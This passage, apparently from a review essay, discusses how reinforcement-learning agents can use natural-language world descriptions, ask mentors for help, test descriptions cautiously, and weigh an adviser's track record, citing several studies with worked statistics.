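If a second, independent source with the same record is also silent, the probability falls from 2.6% to about 0.3%. But two people who trained from the same handbook probably overlook the same things, in which case the second person's silence adds little.

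### What words convey poorly

Descriptions omit some information because it is hard to put into words. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) describes language as a partial and lossy view of the world's state. Many states fit the same sentence. For example, "The cup is near the edge" is true of a cup that will stay put and of one that will fall at the next bump. Text alone therefore doesn't determine the dynamics, and adding more text of the same kind may not determine them either.

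The designer of an invented game can avoid this problem by writing down every rule, which nobody can do for a warehouse floor. Alaswad and colleagues wrote complete rules for a game called FLUX and turned them into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models playing from text won 11%.

Exact quantities are often hard to get right. In early experiments with CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Six and colleagues found that some of their programs had sensible equations of motion but poorly fitted numbers. The description can supply some of the details and data the rest. When Aguilar Martín gave the language model the form and location of the two-dimensional region and withheld only one number, the model inferred that number exactly in all 20 attempts, but it never got the numbers right when it also had to work out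 the location.

An agent doesn't always need to know the wall's exact position. If the wall blocks the way to the large reward, the cart should go left no matter how far away the wall is. "There is a wall on the right" would be enough for that decision, but the cart would need the position to stop just short of the wall.

Motor skills are even harder to describe. A person can tell a robot to keep a pole upright, but balancing it takes constant small corrections that the person may be unable to put into words. Players in Colas and colleagues' study likewise gained little from advice in games that needed fast reactions. In such cases, a demonstration or some practice in a simulator is probably a better use of a teacher's time, and the teacher can then describe only the hazards that the practice might miss.

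### Asking questions

An agent could fill some gaps in the description by asking questions. In *Ask Before You Act*, Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to put yes-or-no questions to a program with complete knowledge of a small grid world. Typical questions are "red door is closed" and "green goal is north". The agent trained in two rooms and then moved to four larger ones, where it kept learning. It scored 0.711 on average, compared with 0.202 for an agent that couldn't ask questions.

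The agent still scored 0.565 when the program answered at random in the new rooms, so correct answers accounted for only about 29% of this gain. That estimate is uncertain because scores varied widely between the seven runs. The agent mostly asked about the green goal, probably because it had lost reward in training by asking about absent objects, and the goal was always present. It also asked a question at every step, or up to 100 times per episode in the new rooms, which few people would put up with. The questions were about the location and state of objects, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can ask about the dynamics.

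*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) explains why an agent sometimes has to ask for help. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Without help, it has to guess, and it can't undo a wrong choice. When the paper's agent is in a situation unlike those it already knows, it asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Otherwise, it relies on what it learned in similar situations.

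They proved that both the agent's total loss compared with the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, so it eventually does almost as well as the mentor and rarely asks, though this can take a long time. Their upper bound on the loss grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10.

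The proof also depends on similar-looking situations having similar answers. A freshly waxed floor may look just like a dry one, and then the agent wouldn't ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that an agent needs a way to decide when to ask, as well as permission to ask.

A wrong description makes that decision harder, because an agent that asks when its candidate rules disagree won't ask about a false rule that they all share. Pinductor has a similar limitation. It looks for transitions on which its candidate programs disagree, but only in situations that appear in its recordings, and the demonstrations in Block never reached the disputed edge. Comparing programs from all ten runs at the edge would have revealed the disagreement, and one question to a person could have settled it.

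### Checking cautiously

An agent can also test a description before relying on it. A robot told that a floor has good grip could brake in the middle of an empty room before it drives near a staircase. The check takes a few seconds, and a skid there does no harm. But some hazards can't be tested safely, and the agent can't check everything.

An agent should at least check the description where it plans to go. Aguilar Martín showed why with an invented game called Beacon. Each of two players has a hidden type and must choose the safe move for that type in eight rounds, or lose at once. The survivors then guess each other's type, which their moves have already revealed. Two players moving at random both survive to guess in only one game in 65,536 on average. Aguilar Martín deliberately made a program draw the wrong conclusion in the final round. The program made no errors in a test of 2,000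 random games, then lost all 1,200 of its real games. Replacing one of the 2,000 test games with a game by a skilled planner exposed the fault.

The paper also shows that if a program passes N fresh test games after it is finished, we can be 95% confident that the chance of meeting an error in another game of the same kind is at most ln 20 / N, or about 3/N. For 2,000 random games, this limit is 0.15%. It held for random games of Beacon but was no help for skilled play, because every skilled game reached the error. If half of the 2,000 games are played by a skilled player, the limit for that player's games is about 0.3%.

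Tests based on skilled play can still miss an omission in the description. In the cart task, a planner with the true rules goes left and never touches the wall, while a planner misled by the description goes right. The tests therefore also need to cover what the agent itself intends to do. For a real robot, that means trying its plan slowly, with a person ready to stop it.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) presents a method that reduces how much a person has to watch the agent. The agent learns to detect and avoid states it can't recover from by itself, and calls a person if it enters one, for example after a robot arm pushes an object off a table. This saves the person's time, but the call comes only after the object has fallen.

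### Weighing a source by its record

If mistakes do little harm, an agent can treat a description as probably true and revise that belief as evidence comes in. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) works this out for text puzzles in which the usual tool, such as a key for a chest, normally works 80% of the time. Occasionally the rule has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. If p is the probability that the rule has changed, the key works with probability 0.8(1 − p) and the hammer with probability p, so the agent should switch once p exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. If p starts at 5%, one failure raises it to 21% and a second to 57%, so the agent should try the key twice before using the hammer.

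An agent can't learn this way from a fatal failure. Even when failures are harmless, experience may not overcome bad advice quickly. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) compares action advice at three levels of quality. On two easy tasks, agents with bad advice caught up within a million steps. On the hardest task, the average reward of agents with bad advice levelled off near 0.1, while agents with better advice started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

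People can help by stating how sure they are of their advice. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), advisers rate how beneficial a state is and how uncertain they are, and these ratings change how likely the agent is to move to that state. This takes the adviser little extra time, but a confident adviser can still be wrong, so the agent also needs a record of how often the adviser has been right.

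It is hard to measure how often a source overlooks rare dangers. To be 95% confident that it overlooks fewer than 1% of them, someone would need to check it against a list of 299 dangers and find that it had mentioned every one. They would have to compile the list without the source's help, which takes much of the searching that the description was supposed to save.
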